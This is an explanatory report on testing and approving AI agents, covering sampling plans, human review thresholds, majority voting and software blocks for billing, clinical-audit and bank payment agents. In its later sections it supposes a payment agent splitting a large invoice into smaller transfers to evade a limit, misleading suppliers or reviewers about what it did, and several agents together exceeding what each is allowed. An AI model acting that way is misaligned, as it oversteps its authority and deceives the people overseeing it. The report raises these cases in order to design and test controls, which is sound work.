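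At the current mix, testing equal numbers is about as precise as testing proportionally. The standard error of the estimate, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is 0.31 percentage points for the equal test and 0.32 for the proportional one. At a contested share of 20%, it is 0.38 points for the equal test. It is 0.94 points for the proportional test if the company reweights the results, because that test contained so few contested conversations. The simple limit of 16 failures doesn't apply to weighted results, so the company would have to calculate a confidence bound for the weighted estimate.

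The company may not know the mix of requests exactly. Tunctürk and colleagues first assumed that 20% of requests belonged to one of two types, then let the share lie anywhere from 5% to 35%. The range of possible failure rates for their system widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about the agents contributed more to this range than uncertainty about use. For the billing service, an equally wide range for the share would be decisive, because the failure rate would be 1.1% at one end and 4.5% at the other.

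Tracking the mix of requests takes less work than repeating the test, because the company can count contested requests without judging whether the service handled them well. It would still need to check occasionally whether the failure rate within each type has changed, because contested requests that follow a price rise may be harder than those in the original test.

### Types of request missing from the test

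A type of request that makes up 0.1% of the total has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 random conversations. Its absence alone doesn't invalidate the confidence bound, which applies to the average over all requests that could have been sampled. Rare types had a chance of selection in proportion to their frequency, and the formula already accounts for the chance that a sample misses them.

The bound offers no such protection against a type of request that had no chance of being selected. If the company draws its test from last year's disputes, the test will include none about a tariff introduced this spring. If people write the scenarios, they may not think of a family disputing the bill of a relative who has died. For such a type, *Q*(*x*) is zero, so the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) is undefined, and there are no results to apply it to. Zhao makes the same point about reusing fault-finding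 tests, which can contribute to a reliability estimate only if they include every kind of request the claim covers.

The company can still calculate a worst case. Suppose that a share *u* of future requests belongs to types missing from the test, and that the service fails every one of them. If *p*<sub>U</sub> is the upper bound for the types in the test, the overall failure rate is at most

$$(1-u)p_U+u$$

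After 10 failures in 1,000 conversations, *p*<sub>U</sub> is 1.69%, and the worst-case failure rate stays below 2.5% if *u* is at most about 0.8%. After 16 failures, *u* can be at most about 0.08%. If untested types make up more than 2.5% of requests, even a perfect result on the others can't rule out a failure rate above the limit.

The company also has to estimate *u* for types it has never seen. Tunctürk and colleagues give a formula for the range of a type's expected share when the log contains *m* examples of it among *M* requests:

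$$\frac{m}{s+M}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{m+s}{s+M}$$

The number *s* sets the weight given to assumptions made before looking at the log. With *s* = 2, a type that never appears in a log of 1,000 requests has an expected share between 0 and 0.2%. With only 50 requests, the upper figure is 3.8%, which by itself exceeds the 2.5% limit in the worst case. The range applies to one type that the tester has already named, and several missing types could add up to more. It also assumes that future use will resemble the log, so it doesn't cover requests about a tariff introduced later.

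A small additional test can reduce the worst case considerably. Suppose disputes about the new tariff will make up 2% of requests, and the service handles 25 randomly chosen ones without a serious failure. The upper bound for this type is 11.3%, which is weak evidence on its own but much better than assuming a failure rate of 100%. Combined with 10 failures in the original 1,000 conversations, it gives an overall limit of

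$$0.98\times1.69\%+0.02\times11.3\%\approx1.9\%$$

This is below 2.5%, but the combined figure has only 90% confidence because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being too low. Calculating each bound at 97.5% confidence would restore 95% confidence overall and still give a limit of about 2.1%.

If the company can't obtain realistic examples of a type of request, it can exclude that type from the approval and send those customers to a person. When a dispute is easy to identify from the account, such as one about a new tariff, ordinary software can redirect the customer before the request reaches the service. Otherwise the service has to detect requests outside its approval, and the company needs to test how often it does so.

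## Approving an agent together with its human reviewers

When the company sends some billing disputes to a person, customers receive the combined output of the agent and its reviewers, so the company could test and approve the two together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, or READY. The agent finishes every task, a person reviews the results with low stated confidence, and the test estimates how often the final result is right. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

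They tested READY on 16 agent systems, using 750 clinical audits from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that much the same team had described a month earlier. The audits are built from the de-identified records of one academic medical centre. In each audit, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or report that data are missing or that the evidence is medically ambiguous, and it states its confidence as a percentage. An audit succeeds if the answer matches a reference verdict, which is sometimes that data are missing.

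### Choosing and testing a review threshold

Under READY, the company accepts an answer without review if its stated confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person. Let *c* be the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the success rate among them, and *a*<sub>h</sub> the success rate of the reviewed cases. The reliability of the combined system is

$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,a_h$$

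Chatrath and colleagues measured *c* and *a*. Nobody reviewed the low-confidence answers in their experiment, so they assumed that review would give the right result 90% of the time.

They split the cases at random into 375 for development and 375 for qualification. They used the development cases to look for the threshold that required the least review while keeping the estimated reliability at least five percentage points above the target. They then fixed that threshold, applied it to the qualification cases, and calculated a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on *a* from the accepted answers. Putting this bound into the formula gives a lower bound on *R*, and the system qualifies if that bound reaches the target. Zhao's rule for the billing service works the same way, but with an upper bound on failures instead of a lower bound on successes.

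With a target of 76%, the frozen threshold for Claude Sonnet 5 sent 111 of the 375 qualification cases to review. The published percentages imply that 221 of the other 264 answers were right, or 83.7%, with a lower bound of about 79.5%. The lower bound for the combined system is therefore

$$\frac{264}{375}\times0.795+\frac{111}{375}\times0.90\approx0.826$$

The table compares this result with three others.

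| System | Accuracy on development cases | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualifies at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

GLM-5.2 fails because the lower bound on its reliability is below the target, even though the estimate itself is above it. It would fail even with perfect reviewers, since they would see only a tenth of its work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five different confidence levels, and no threshold met the development target except one that sent everything to reviewers. With everything reviewed, it "qualifies" at exactly 90%, the figure the researchers assumed for the reviewers.

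The five-point margin is needed because a threshold that barely meets the target on the development cases often does so partly by luck. Across the 16 systems and 31 targets, 95% of the frozen thresholds qualified with the margin and only 46% without it. A team whose system fails has to find new qualification cases before it tries another threshold, because otherwise it would be retaking the same test.

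Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the development half of the cases, yet GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the confidence scores. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, Sonnet 5 gives the right one the higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. On the qualification half, however, the published results by type of verdict imply an accuracy of about 75% for Sonnet 5 and 69% for GPT-5.4, so the two systems were probably less evenly matched than the development results suggest.

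The amount of review at a single target is also a noisy measure, because each system reports only certain confidence levels. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 had the same accuracy on the development cases, and Qwen had better confidence scores. But Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

### What a 76% target shows

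A 76% target allows nearly one audit in four to fail. If review works as assumed, qualifying is evidence that the failure rate is no higher than 24%, but not that it is below 5% or 1%, the range in which most sampling plans operate. The plan that samples 125 tasks and allows three failures would approve a system with a 24% failure rate less than once in a billion tests.

A larger test would make little difference. If an agent worked without review, 375 independent cases with no more than 11 failures would support a 95% target, but the agents in the study fail far too often for that. Human review would not raise reliability to 95% either. Chatrath and colleagues point out that no threshold can give a reliability above 90%, because reviewed cases are assumed to succeed 90% of the time and accepted answers did worse than that at every threshold they observed.

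Reviewers this unreliable would do harm if the agent were much better. Suppose an agent fails 1% of its tasks, and a company sends a random 30% of all its tasks to reviewers who get 90% right. The failure rate rises to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. Real reviewers would probably leave many correct answers alone, so the formula is too pessimistic here. A company that wants a low failure rate therefore has to measure how often reviewers correct wrong answers and how often they spoil right ones.

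The 76% also depends on what counts as success. In a second analysis, Chatrath and colleagues counted an audit as a failure if the agent took a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a medical event from an administrative code alone, even when the verdict was right. This raised the share of cases sent to review from 53.0% to 69.8%, averaged over all targets and systems. Under the stricter definition, all three Gemini systems needed full review at the 76% target.

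Finally, the result applies to a particular mix of cases. The READY paper describes the mix of verdicts as natural, but Chatrath and colleagues had balanced the benchmark to include enough cases with missing or conflicting evidence. They warn that the benchmark doesn't show how common each outcome is in clinical practice. A hospital with easier audits might need less review than READY suggests, but would have to reweight the results to find out.

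### Rectifying inspection

Factories have combined partial and full checking for a century. In Bell's procedure for telephone parts, an example of *rectifying inspection*, inspectors check the whole lot if a sample from it fails. Defects reach the customer only in the uninspected part of accepted lots.

The *average outgoing quality*, or AOQ, is the average share of defective items after this process, so a lower figure is better. A lot of *N* items has *N* − *n* uninspected items if the plan accepts it, and a share *p* of those are defective. If inspectors replace every defective item they find, this gives

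$$\text{AOQ}=p\,P_a(p)\,\frac{N-n}{N}$$

For very large lots, the last fraction is close to 1, so the AOQ is about *p* times the probability of acceptance. The table gives the AOQ, calculated this way, for the plan with *n* = 125 and *c* = 3.

| Failure rate before inspection | Lots accepted | Average failure rate after inspection | Share of work inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 0.96% | 4% |
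| 2% | 76% | 1.52% | 24% |
| 2.4% | 65% | 1.55% | 35% |
| 3% | 48% | 1.44% | 52% |
| 5% | 12% | 0.62% | 88% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 99.9% |

The AOQ is low when the process is good, because there are few defects, and also when it is bad, because inspectors end up checking almost everything. It peaks in between, at a value called the *average outgoing quality limit*, or AOQL. For this plan the AOQL is about 1.55%, at an incoming failure rate of about 2.4%. The customer gets this protection even if nobody knows the true failure rate, but only as an average over many lots. If the process fails steadily at 2.4%, the unread part of an accepted lot still has a failure rate of about 2.4%.

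Chatrath and colleagues don't discuss rectifying inspection, but their formula has the same structure. In both cases, some work goes out unchecked and people check the rest, so the final failure rate is a weighted average of the two parts:

$$\text{rectifying inspection: }\; P_a\,p+(1-P_a)\times 0$$

$$\text{READY: }\; c\,(1-a)+(1-c)(1-a_h)$$

READY's main advantage is that it chooses individual cases for review. By Mood's theorem, rectifying inspection of a stable process amounts to checking a random share of the work. If the hospital had sent a random 29.6% of Sonnet 5's qualification cases to the same reviewers, the combined reliability would have been about 80%. Choosing the cases by confidence raised it to 85.6%.

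In rectifying inspection, worse work automatically leads to more checking. READY lacks this advantage because its threshold applies only to the confidence the agent reports. Suppose an update lowers the success rate of Sonnet 5's accepted answers from 83.7% to 70% but leaves its confidence scores unchanged. The hospital would still review 29.6% of cases, and combined reliability would fall to about 75.9%, just below the target. READY therefore has no equivalent of the AOQL, and the hospital would need to keep checking some high-confidence answers to notice the change.

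### How good the reviewers are

The limit of 1.55% assumes that inspectors find every defect when they check a whole lot. If they judge the sample correctly but miss a tenth of the defects during the full check, the average outgoing failure rate is 1.64% when the incoming rate is 2.4%, and 2.0% when the incoming rate is 20%. The outgoing rate keeps rising with the incoming rate, so the limit no longer holds.

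READY also assumes the reviewers' 90% success rate, and the benchmark provides some evidence about it. Chatrath and colleagues had three AI models produce the reference verdicts and asked clinicians to check a sample. The clinicians' verdicts matched the reference in 64 of 70 cases, or 91%, which is close to the assumed rate. They matched in all 46 cases on which the three models had agreed, but in only 18 of the 24 on which the models had split two to one. If low-confidence answers tend to involve similarly difficult cases, the reviewers' success rate could be closer to 75%. On a separate set of 25 cases, two clinicians agreed with each other 80% of the time.

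These checks were easier than a full review in one respect because the clinicians received the models' reports and didn't have to search the patient records themselves. The comparison treats the models' verdict as correct, so some of the disagreements may be errors in that verdict.

Chatrath and colleagues calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each frozen threshold would still qualify: 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. With reviewers who are right 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would therefore qualify and GPT-5.4 would not. When they repeated the whole procedure with a reviewer success rate of 80%, nine of the 16 systems qualified at the 76% target only by sending every case to a person.

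A reviewer's success may also depend on what the agent has written. The READY paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. It also cites research on people who rely too heavily on an AI's answer. A hospital could measure its reviewers' success rate by mixing low-confidence reports with known answers into their ordinary work. Its lower bound on reliability should then account for the uncertainty in both the reviewers' measured success rate and the agent's.

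### Cases that fail together

READY counts repeated runs of the same task as a single case in its statistics. Cases from the same patient, customer or site may also fail together, so the calculation has to account for this grouping. For example, if a patient's record gives the wrong date for a scan, an agent may make a mistake in every audit that depends on that date.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose that each patient contributes *m* cases. Let *X*<sub>i</sub> equal 1 if case *i* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let σ<sup>2</sup> be the variance of each *X*<sub>i</sub>. Two cases from different patients are independent, while two from the same patient have a correlation of ρ, and therefore a covariance of ρσ<sup>2</sup>. The variance of one patient's total number of failures is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

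$$\text{Var}(X_1+\dots+X_m)=m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

If the cases were independent, the variance would be *mσ*<sup>2</sup>. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which shows how much the grouping increases the variance of the estimated failure rate. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

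$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With five cases per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, so a test of 750 cases from 150 patients is as informative as 341 independent cases. If the correlation were 1, the test would be as informative as 150 independent cases, one for each patient.

Adding patients is more useful than adding cases for the same patients. At a correlation of 0.3, two cases from each of 375 patients would be worth 577 independent cases, even though the total is still 750. The cases from one patient are never worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent cases, however many the tester takes.

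Grouping cases also weakens a sampling plan for both sides. Suppose a hospital uses the plan that allows three failures in 125 cases, but takes five cases from each of 25 patients. If failure rates vary between patients according to a beta distribution, a common model for such variation, a correlation of 0.3 between cases from the same patient has the following effect.

| True failure rate | Approval with independent cases | Approval with five cases per patient |
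|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 89% |
| 5% | 12% | 24% |

The producer's risk nearly triples and the consumer's risk doubles. Bad agents pass more often because their failures are concentrated in fewer patients, and a sample of 25 patients can easily miss most of them. Good agents are rejected more often because a single difficult patient can produce four failures.

The benchmark's 750 cases are also grouped by question, with 30 patients for each of 25 audit questions. Average accuracy across the 16 systems was 91.7% on a question about end-of-life care but 37.1% on one about the severity of pneumonia. Chatrath and colleagues split the cases at random, regardless of question, and their lower bounds treat the accepted answers as independent. This is reasonable for a hospital that will use only these 25 questions in about the same proportions. But a hospital that wants to know how an agent would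 handle other audit questions has a sample of 25 questions rather than 750 independent cases.

Even a small correlation matters with groups of 30. A correlation of 0.1 gives the full benchmark a design effect of 3.9, so its 750 cases are worth about 192 independent cases. An approximate correction to the qualification results would leave Sonnet 5's lower bound above 80%. GPT-5.6 Luna qualified with a lower bound of 76.4%, which would fall below 76%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend a more direct correction: resampling whole groups when calculating the confidence bound.

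### Voting among agents

Shared causes of failure also limit what a company can gain by replacing human reviewers with more agents. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) divide a job into small steps, have several language models do each step, and take the majority answer. They work for Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, and say their design meets the manufacturing standard it is named after, 3.4 defects per million.

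Their main calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. If each of five models is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least three are wrong is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.05^3\,0.95^2+\binom{5}{4}0.05^4\,0.95+0.05^5\approx0.12\%$$

Patel and colleagues give a failure rate of 3.4 per million for 13 models. The binomial formula gives about one per million, and both figures assume that the models fail independently. An appendix to the paper states that the defect rates follow directly from this formula, so they are not separate evidence that the design works.

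The paper also has a formula for correlated errors. It assumes that with probability ρ the models all succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. The failure rate is then

$$\rho\,p+(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}}$$

where *p* is the error rate of one model and *P*<sub>ind</sub> is the failure rate of the vote when errors are independent. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. With *p* at 5%, the first term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 failures per million. More voters can't reduce that term. To reach 3.4 per million with 13 models, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005. The paper nevertheless concludes that the design could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99 with 11 models, which contradicts its own formula. It does acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share.

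The clinical audits include an example of such an error. A patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen, and the question depended on whether the fluid was infected. Nobody had tested it, so the right answer was that data were missing. Chatrath and colleagues report that 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and 12 of those gave the same one. Seven had ruled out infection without a test result. A majority vote would have confirmed the wrong answer, even though the systems came from several developers. The researchers chose this single case to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. But the 13 systems stated confidences of 78% to 100%, so a rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a person could have let many of these errors through.

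## Approving a bank's payment agent against rare, severe failures

A bank may never recover a payment it should not have sent. Suppose a bank's agent can pay suppliers' invoices of up to $10,000 on its own but must ask a person about larger ones. If it handles a million invoices a year and gets 99.9% of them right, it still gets a thousand wrong. A thousand missing reference numbers would be a nuisance, but a thousand unauthorised transfers could cost the bank millions of dollars. An average failure rate counts both kinds of error equally, so the bank needs to count them separately.

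### Critical, major and minor defects

Factories sort defects by their consequences. Under MIL-STD-105E, the military standard used earlier for weekly batches, a defect is *critical* if experience suggests it would endanger people who use or depend on the product, or would stop a major item such as a ship or an aircraft from performing its function. A *major* defect is less serious but would probably cause a failure or make the product much less useful. A *minor* defect has little effect on use.

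The bank could sort an agent's failures in the same way and set a separate limit for each class. The table uses the standard's 125-item sample, with an AQL of 1% for major failures and 4% for minor ones.

| Class | Example for a payment agent | Failures allowed in 125 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Sends a transfer above its authority | 0 |
| Major | Pays a supplier a week late | 3 |
| Minor | Leaves the reference field blank | 10 |

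An agent that made three payments late and left ten references blank would pass this test, but the bank would reject an agent that made one unauthorised transfer and did everything else perfectly.

A practical reason to allow no critical failures is that if the bank approved the agent after seeing it send an unauthorised transfer, the bank would be knowingly accepting a dangerous fault. But a sample of 125 tasks with no critical failures is weak evidence that the agent has no such fault. An agent that sends unauthorised transfers on 1% of tasks would still pass 28% of the time, so the critical class needs a much larger sample than the other two.

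### Plans that allow no failures

Manufacturers have two well-known sets of plans with an acceptance number of zero. *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Plans* (Squeglia, 2023) has a table designed to protect the consumer at least as well as MIL-STD-105E with less inspection. MIL-STD-1916, issued by the Department of Defense in 1996, also allows no defects in the sample when items simply pass or fail. At the strictest of its seven regular levels, the sample ranges from 1,280 to 3,072 items, depending on lot size. For a critical characteristic, the contractor must also screen every item automatically or use a manufacturing step that can't produce the defect. The sample then checks whether this safeguard works.

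Zero-failure plans require less inspection but raise the producer's risk of having a good lot rejected. SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* explains this by the shape of the OC curve. With no failures allowed, the probability of acceptance is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls most steeply at *p* = 0, where its slope is −*n*. If a plan allows at least one failure, the curve starts out flat, so a producer with a very low failure rate rarely has a lot rejected by chance. Quality Digest therefore considers zero-failure plans viable when a supplier is extremely confident of its quality. According to Minitab's *How do I create an accept on none (C=0) acceptance sampling plan?*, they suit a buyer who has set a limiting quality and a consumer's risk but no AQL. The bank is in this position because it must rule out a particular rate of unauthorised transfers but would call no rate satisfactory.

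Smith (1992), in *Zero Acceptance Number Plans and Zero Defects*, suggests choosing the sample size from a confidence interval. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the bank needs a sample so large that an agent with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

$$(1-p)^n\le0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

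$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The sample size is therefore roughly 3/*p*, and each tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Failures in a million payments at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
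| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 1 |

To show that it can expect less than one unauthorised transfer a year, the bank would have to test about three times as many payments as it makes in a year.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent that fails 0.01% of its tasks is ten times better than the 0.1% limit, but its chance of passing all 2,995 tests is 0.9999<sup>2,995</sup>, or 74%, so the bank would reject it about 26% of the time. To keep the producer's risk to 5%, the developer would need an agent that fails only 0.0017% of its tasks, nearly 60 times better than the limit.

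Allowing a few failures would reduce this risk. With about 6,300 tests and two failures allowed, an agent at the 0.1% limit would still have only a 5% chance of approval, and the agent at 0.01% would pass 97% of the time. This plan distinguishes the two agents better, but it requires twice as many tests. The bank could also have to approve an agent that made two unauthorised transfers during testing. A bank that finds this unacceptable will have to reject more good agents.

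### Testing the invoices that matter

The bank can run fewer tests by choosing invoices that exceed the agent's authority. Suppose that 2% of invoices do. A random sample of 2,995 invoices would include only about 60 of these, and the other 2,935 would not test whether the agent stops when it should. If the bank instead runs 59 tests on invoices that exceed the agent's authority and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the agent wrongly pays fewer than 5% of such invoices. If the agent can make unauthorised transfers only on these invoices, that bound equals 0.1% of all invoices.

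The 0.1% limit is also weak, because by this calculation an agent could meet it and still exceed its authority on nearly one in twenty over-limit invoices. To show that the agent stops on at least 99.9% of over-limit invoices, the bank would need to test it on 2,995 of them, or on about 150,000 invoices drawn at random.

The shortcut fails if other invoices can also lead to an unauthorised transfer. An agent that adds a zero to a $9,000 invoice sends $90,000, and a test of only over-limit invoices would miss this error. The bank therefore also needs to test a random sample of ordinary invoices. It needs to count each invoice as one task, because an agent could pay a $15,000 invoice as two transfers of $7,500, each of which looks acceptable on its own.

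### What testing can show about very low failure rates

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants had already faced a more extreme version of this problem. In 1993, two papers concluded that testing could not show that software met the failure rates these industries required. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of about ten billion hours before it fails. Testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years, and testing ten copies at once would take more than 100,000. A single failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

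Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed its first few bugs. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in the records of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures less than quadrupled. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long period without failures. So a bank that finds one unauthorised transfer in 2,995 tests and has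 the agent fixed has to restart the count.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean test says about future performance. If the tester has no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system survives a further time *t* after running without failure for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, the chance is one half. The same formula works for tasks. After 2,995 failure-free tests, there is about an even chance that the next 2,995 payments will include an unauthorised transfer. The chance that the next 10,000 payments will include no unauthorised transfers is 23%. This doesn't contradict the 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because a rate well below that limit would still produce failures in 10,000 payments.

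Adequate testing is more feasible for the payment agent than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need 16 days of testing to meet their one-in-a-billion target. If the payment agent takes two minutes per invoice, 29,956 tests would take about 1,000 hours, or ten hours with 100 copies running in parallel. Three million tests would take those copies about six weeks.

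The harder problem is finding enough realistic invoices and judging the results correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their earlier paper after nearly two decades of cheaper computing. Testers could by then simulate very long periods of use, so doubts about the test equipment and the judge mattered more than the number of tests. They also explained that they had never set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability anyone could credibly claim for software, though other writers had often credited them with one. What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

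### Prior evidence and proof

Someone who can't run enough tests may be able to make up for it with other evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini showed in a 1993 paper that this takes a lot of evidence. A tester who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe it has that chance before the test begins.

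One source of such a belief is the developer's record. If a team has built ten agents and all ten met their requirement, a tester who knew nothing else about the team could use Littlewood and Strigini's formula to estimate an 11/12 chance, or 92%, that the next agent will meet its requirement too. This estimate assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones, and it still leaves a one-in-twelve chance of a bad agent. For AI agents, the record itself is doubtful. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is often no consensus on how to characterise a single agent's failures or gauge how often they occur.

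Good engineering practice is also evidence of reliability, but nobody knows how strong. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard for electronic systems, still didn't agree on what reliability they could claim after following its recommended practices. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) complains that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare are "so often wrong".

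A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no test can. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that life-critical systems need formal proof, but that engineers can produce one only if they design the system with proof in mind. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

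By 2011 they thought that proof and good practice were best treated as evidence that software has no faults at all, and they called the strength of this evidence the "probability of perfection". In the payment example, suppose the bank has good reason to believe there is a 90% chance that the system has no faults that could send an unauthorised transfer. If it does have such a fault, the worst case is a failure rate of about 0.015%, which is low enough for the fault to escape the test but high enough to matter afterwards. Even allowing for this worst case, after 2,995 clean tests the chance that the next 10,000 payments include no unauthorised transfer is about 95%, compared with 23% for a tester who knew nothing beforehand.

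Nobody could sensibly give a language model a 90% chance of being free of faults, because its output is partly random and no one can write down exactly what it should do with every invoice. But a few lines of ordinary code that compare an amount with a limit could deserve that much confidence, so the bank can move the most important decision out of the agent and into such code. Littlewood and Strigini similarly advised putting the safety functions of other safety-critical systems in separate, simple subsystems. They also cited British nuclear guidelines that never allowed designers to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

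### The Agent Reliability Profile

Limits that software can enforce are central to a recent proposal for banks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* is a working draft that Mike Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency in the United States, circulated with five co-authors in September 2026. Hsu and two of the co-authors are affiliated with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The draft proposes that each deployed agent should have a Profile, a signed statement that the agent works reliably within four kinds of limit. The last column of the table below applies these limits to the payment agent.

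| Limit | What the Profile records | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | One of five tiers, from only making suggestions to acting without approval | Pays routine invoices, asks a person about larger ones |
| Domain | The use case, data, customers and jurisdiction | Invoices from approved suppliers in one country |
| Actions | Which of twelve classes of action the agent may and may not take, ordered by how hard they are to undo | May read invoices and send payments, but not change a supplier's bank details |
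| Controls | Which of 55 safeguards are in place and how the bank has set them | A cap on transfers, and a log of every call to the payment system |

The claim ends at these limits. If the agent starts paying salaries, the Profile provides no evidence about how well it will do so.

A Profile also has *floors*, which are conditions that the agent must meet. Failing even one blocks the Profile, even if the agent's average performance is excellent. In the draft's example of an agent that investigates financial-crime alerts, the floors forbid the agent to try to file a report with the authorities or to invent any fact in a written account. Such a floor is in effect an acceptance number of zero for a critical class of failure.

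But a sampling plan needs a sample size as well as an acceptance number, and Hsu and colleagues leave the sample size open. They say the test plan should set the number of runs, and they list how many times to repeat a test as a question for further research. Suppose a floor allows no unauthorised transfers during the test. An agent that makes one in 1% of tests would have an 82% chance of meeting this floor over 20 tests and almost no chance over 2,995. Two banks could both report that their agents met the floor, though one bank's 20 tests had ruled out only failure rates of 14% or more and the other's 2,995 had ruled out rates of 0.1% or more.

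Some of the floors also lack stated thresholds. For example, an agent has to recognise out-of-domain requests at a rate "above the mandatory threshold", but Hsu and colleagues don't say what the threshold is. They recommend a balanced set of routine, difficult and hostile scenarios, and the results would need the same reweighting as those from the billing-support test.

The Profile has three levels of assurance. The bank only describes the agent and its controls at the first level, tests them at the second, and has an independent assessor test them at the third. Moving from the second level to the third makes the evidence less biased but does not necessarily increase the amount of it. A supervisor comparing two Profiles would therefore need the sample sizes as well as the levels.

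### What a software block can establish

Hsu and colleagues describe a bank agent that investigates payment problems but has no permission to move money. When it tries to make a transfer, the bank's control software blocks the call and logs the attempt. The payment agent needs some permission to move money, but the bank can similarly block any transfer above $10,000 that a person hasn't approved.

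Unlike a sampling plan, the block checks every transfer. A sample of 2,995 invoices can't rule out a failure rate of up to 0.1%, whereas a correct block stops every transfer over the limit, whichever invoice or reasoning led to it. It works regardless of how common large invoices are, and keeps working if the model behind the agent gets worse. The bank still has to check that the block is correct, but that is a much smaller job than checking the agent. The bank can read the code, try amounts just above and below the limit, and confirm that the agent has no other way to send money. This is similar to how MIL-STD-1916 handles critical characteristics, where inspectors use the sample to check the screening.

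Hsu and colleagues propose a separate Profile for platforms on which a bank's staff build many agents. It would make only claims of this type, for example that certain actions are unavailable to every agent on the platform. One counterexample would disprove the claim, so testers would try to break the limit instead of estimating how often it fails. Hsu and colleagues add that such a Profile gives assurance only about containment, not about the quality of any agent's work.

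Even with a perfect block, the payment agent could do a lot of poor work. It could pay the wrong supplier, pay the same invoice twice, or split a large invoice into smaller transfers. It might correctly stop at an over-limit invoice but then tell the supplier that the money is on its way. It might also send a reviewer a misleading approval request. To check that reviewers don't approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues suggest inserting harmless but wrong proposals and counting how many they catch.

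The block can also fail because of how the bank set it up. Hsu and colleagues describe a policy that allows an agent only to read data while its login lets it write. They add that banks with many old systems may struggle to list every tool an agent can reach. In a system of several agents, one may look up an account, another may prepare a transfer and a third may submit it, so together they can do what none could do alone.

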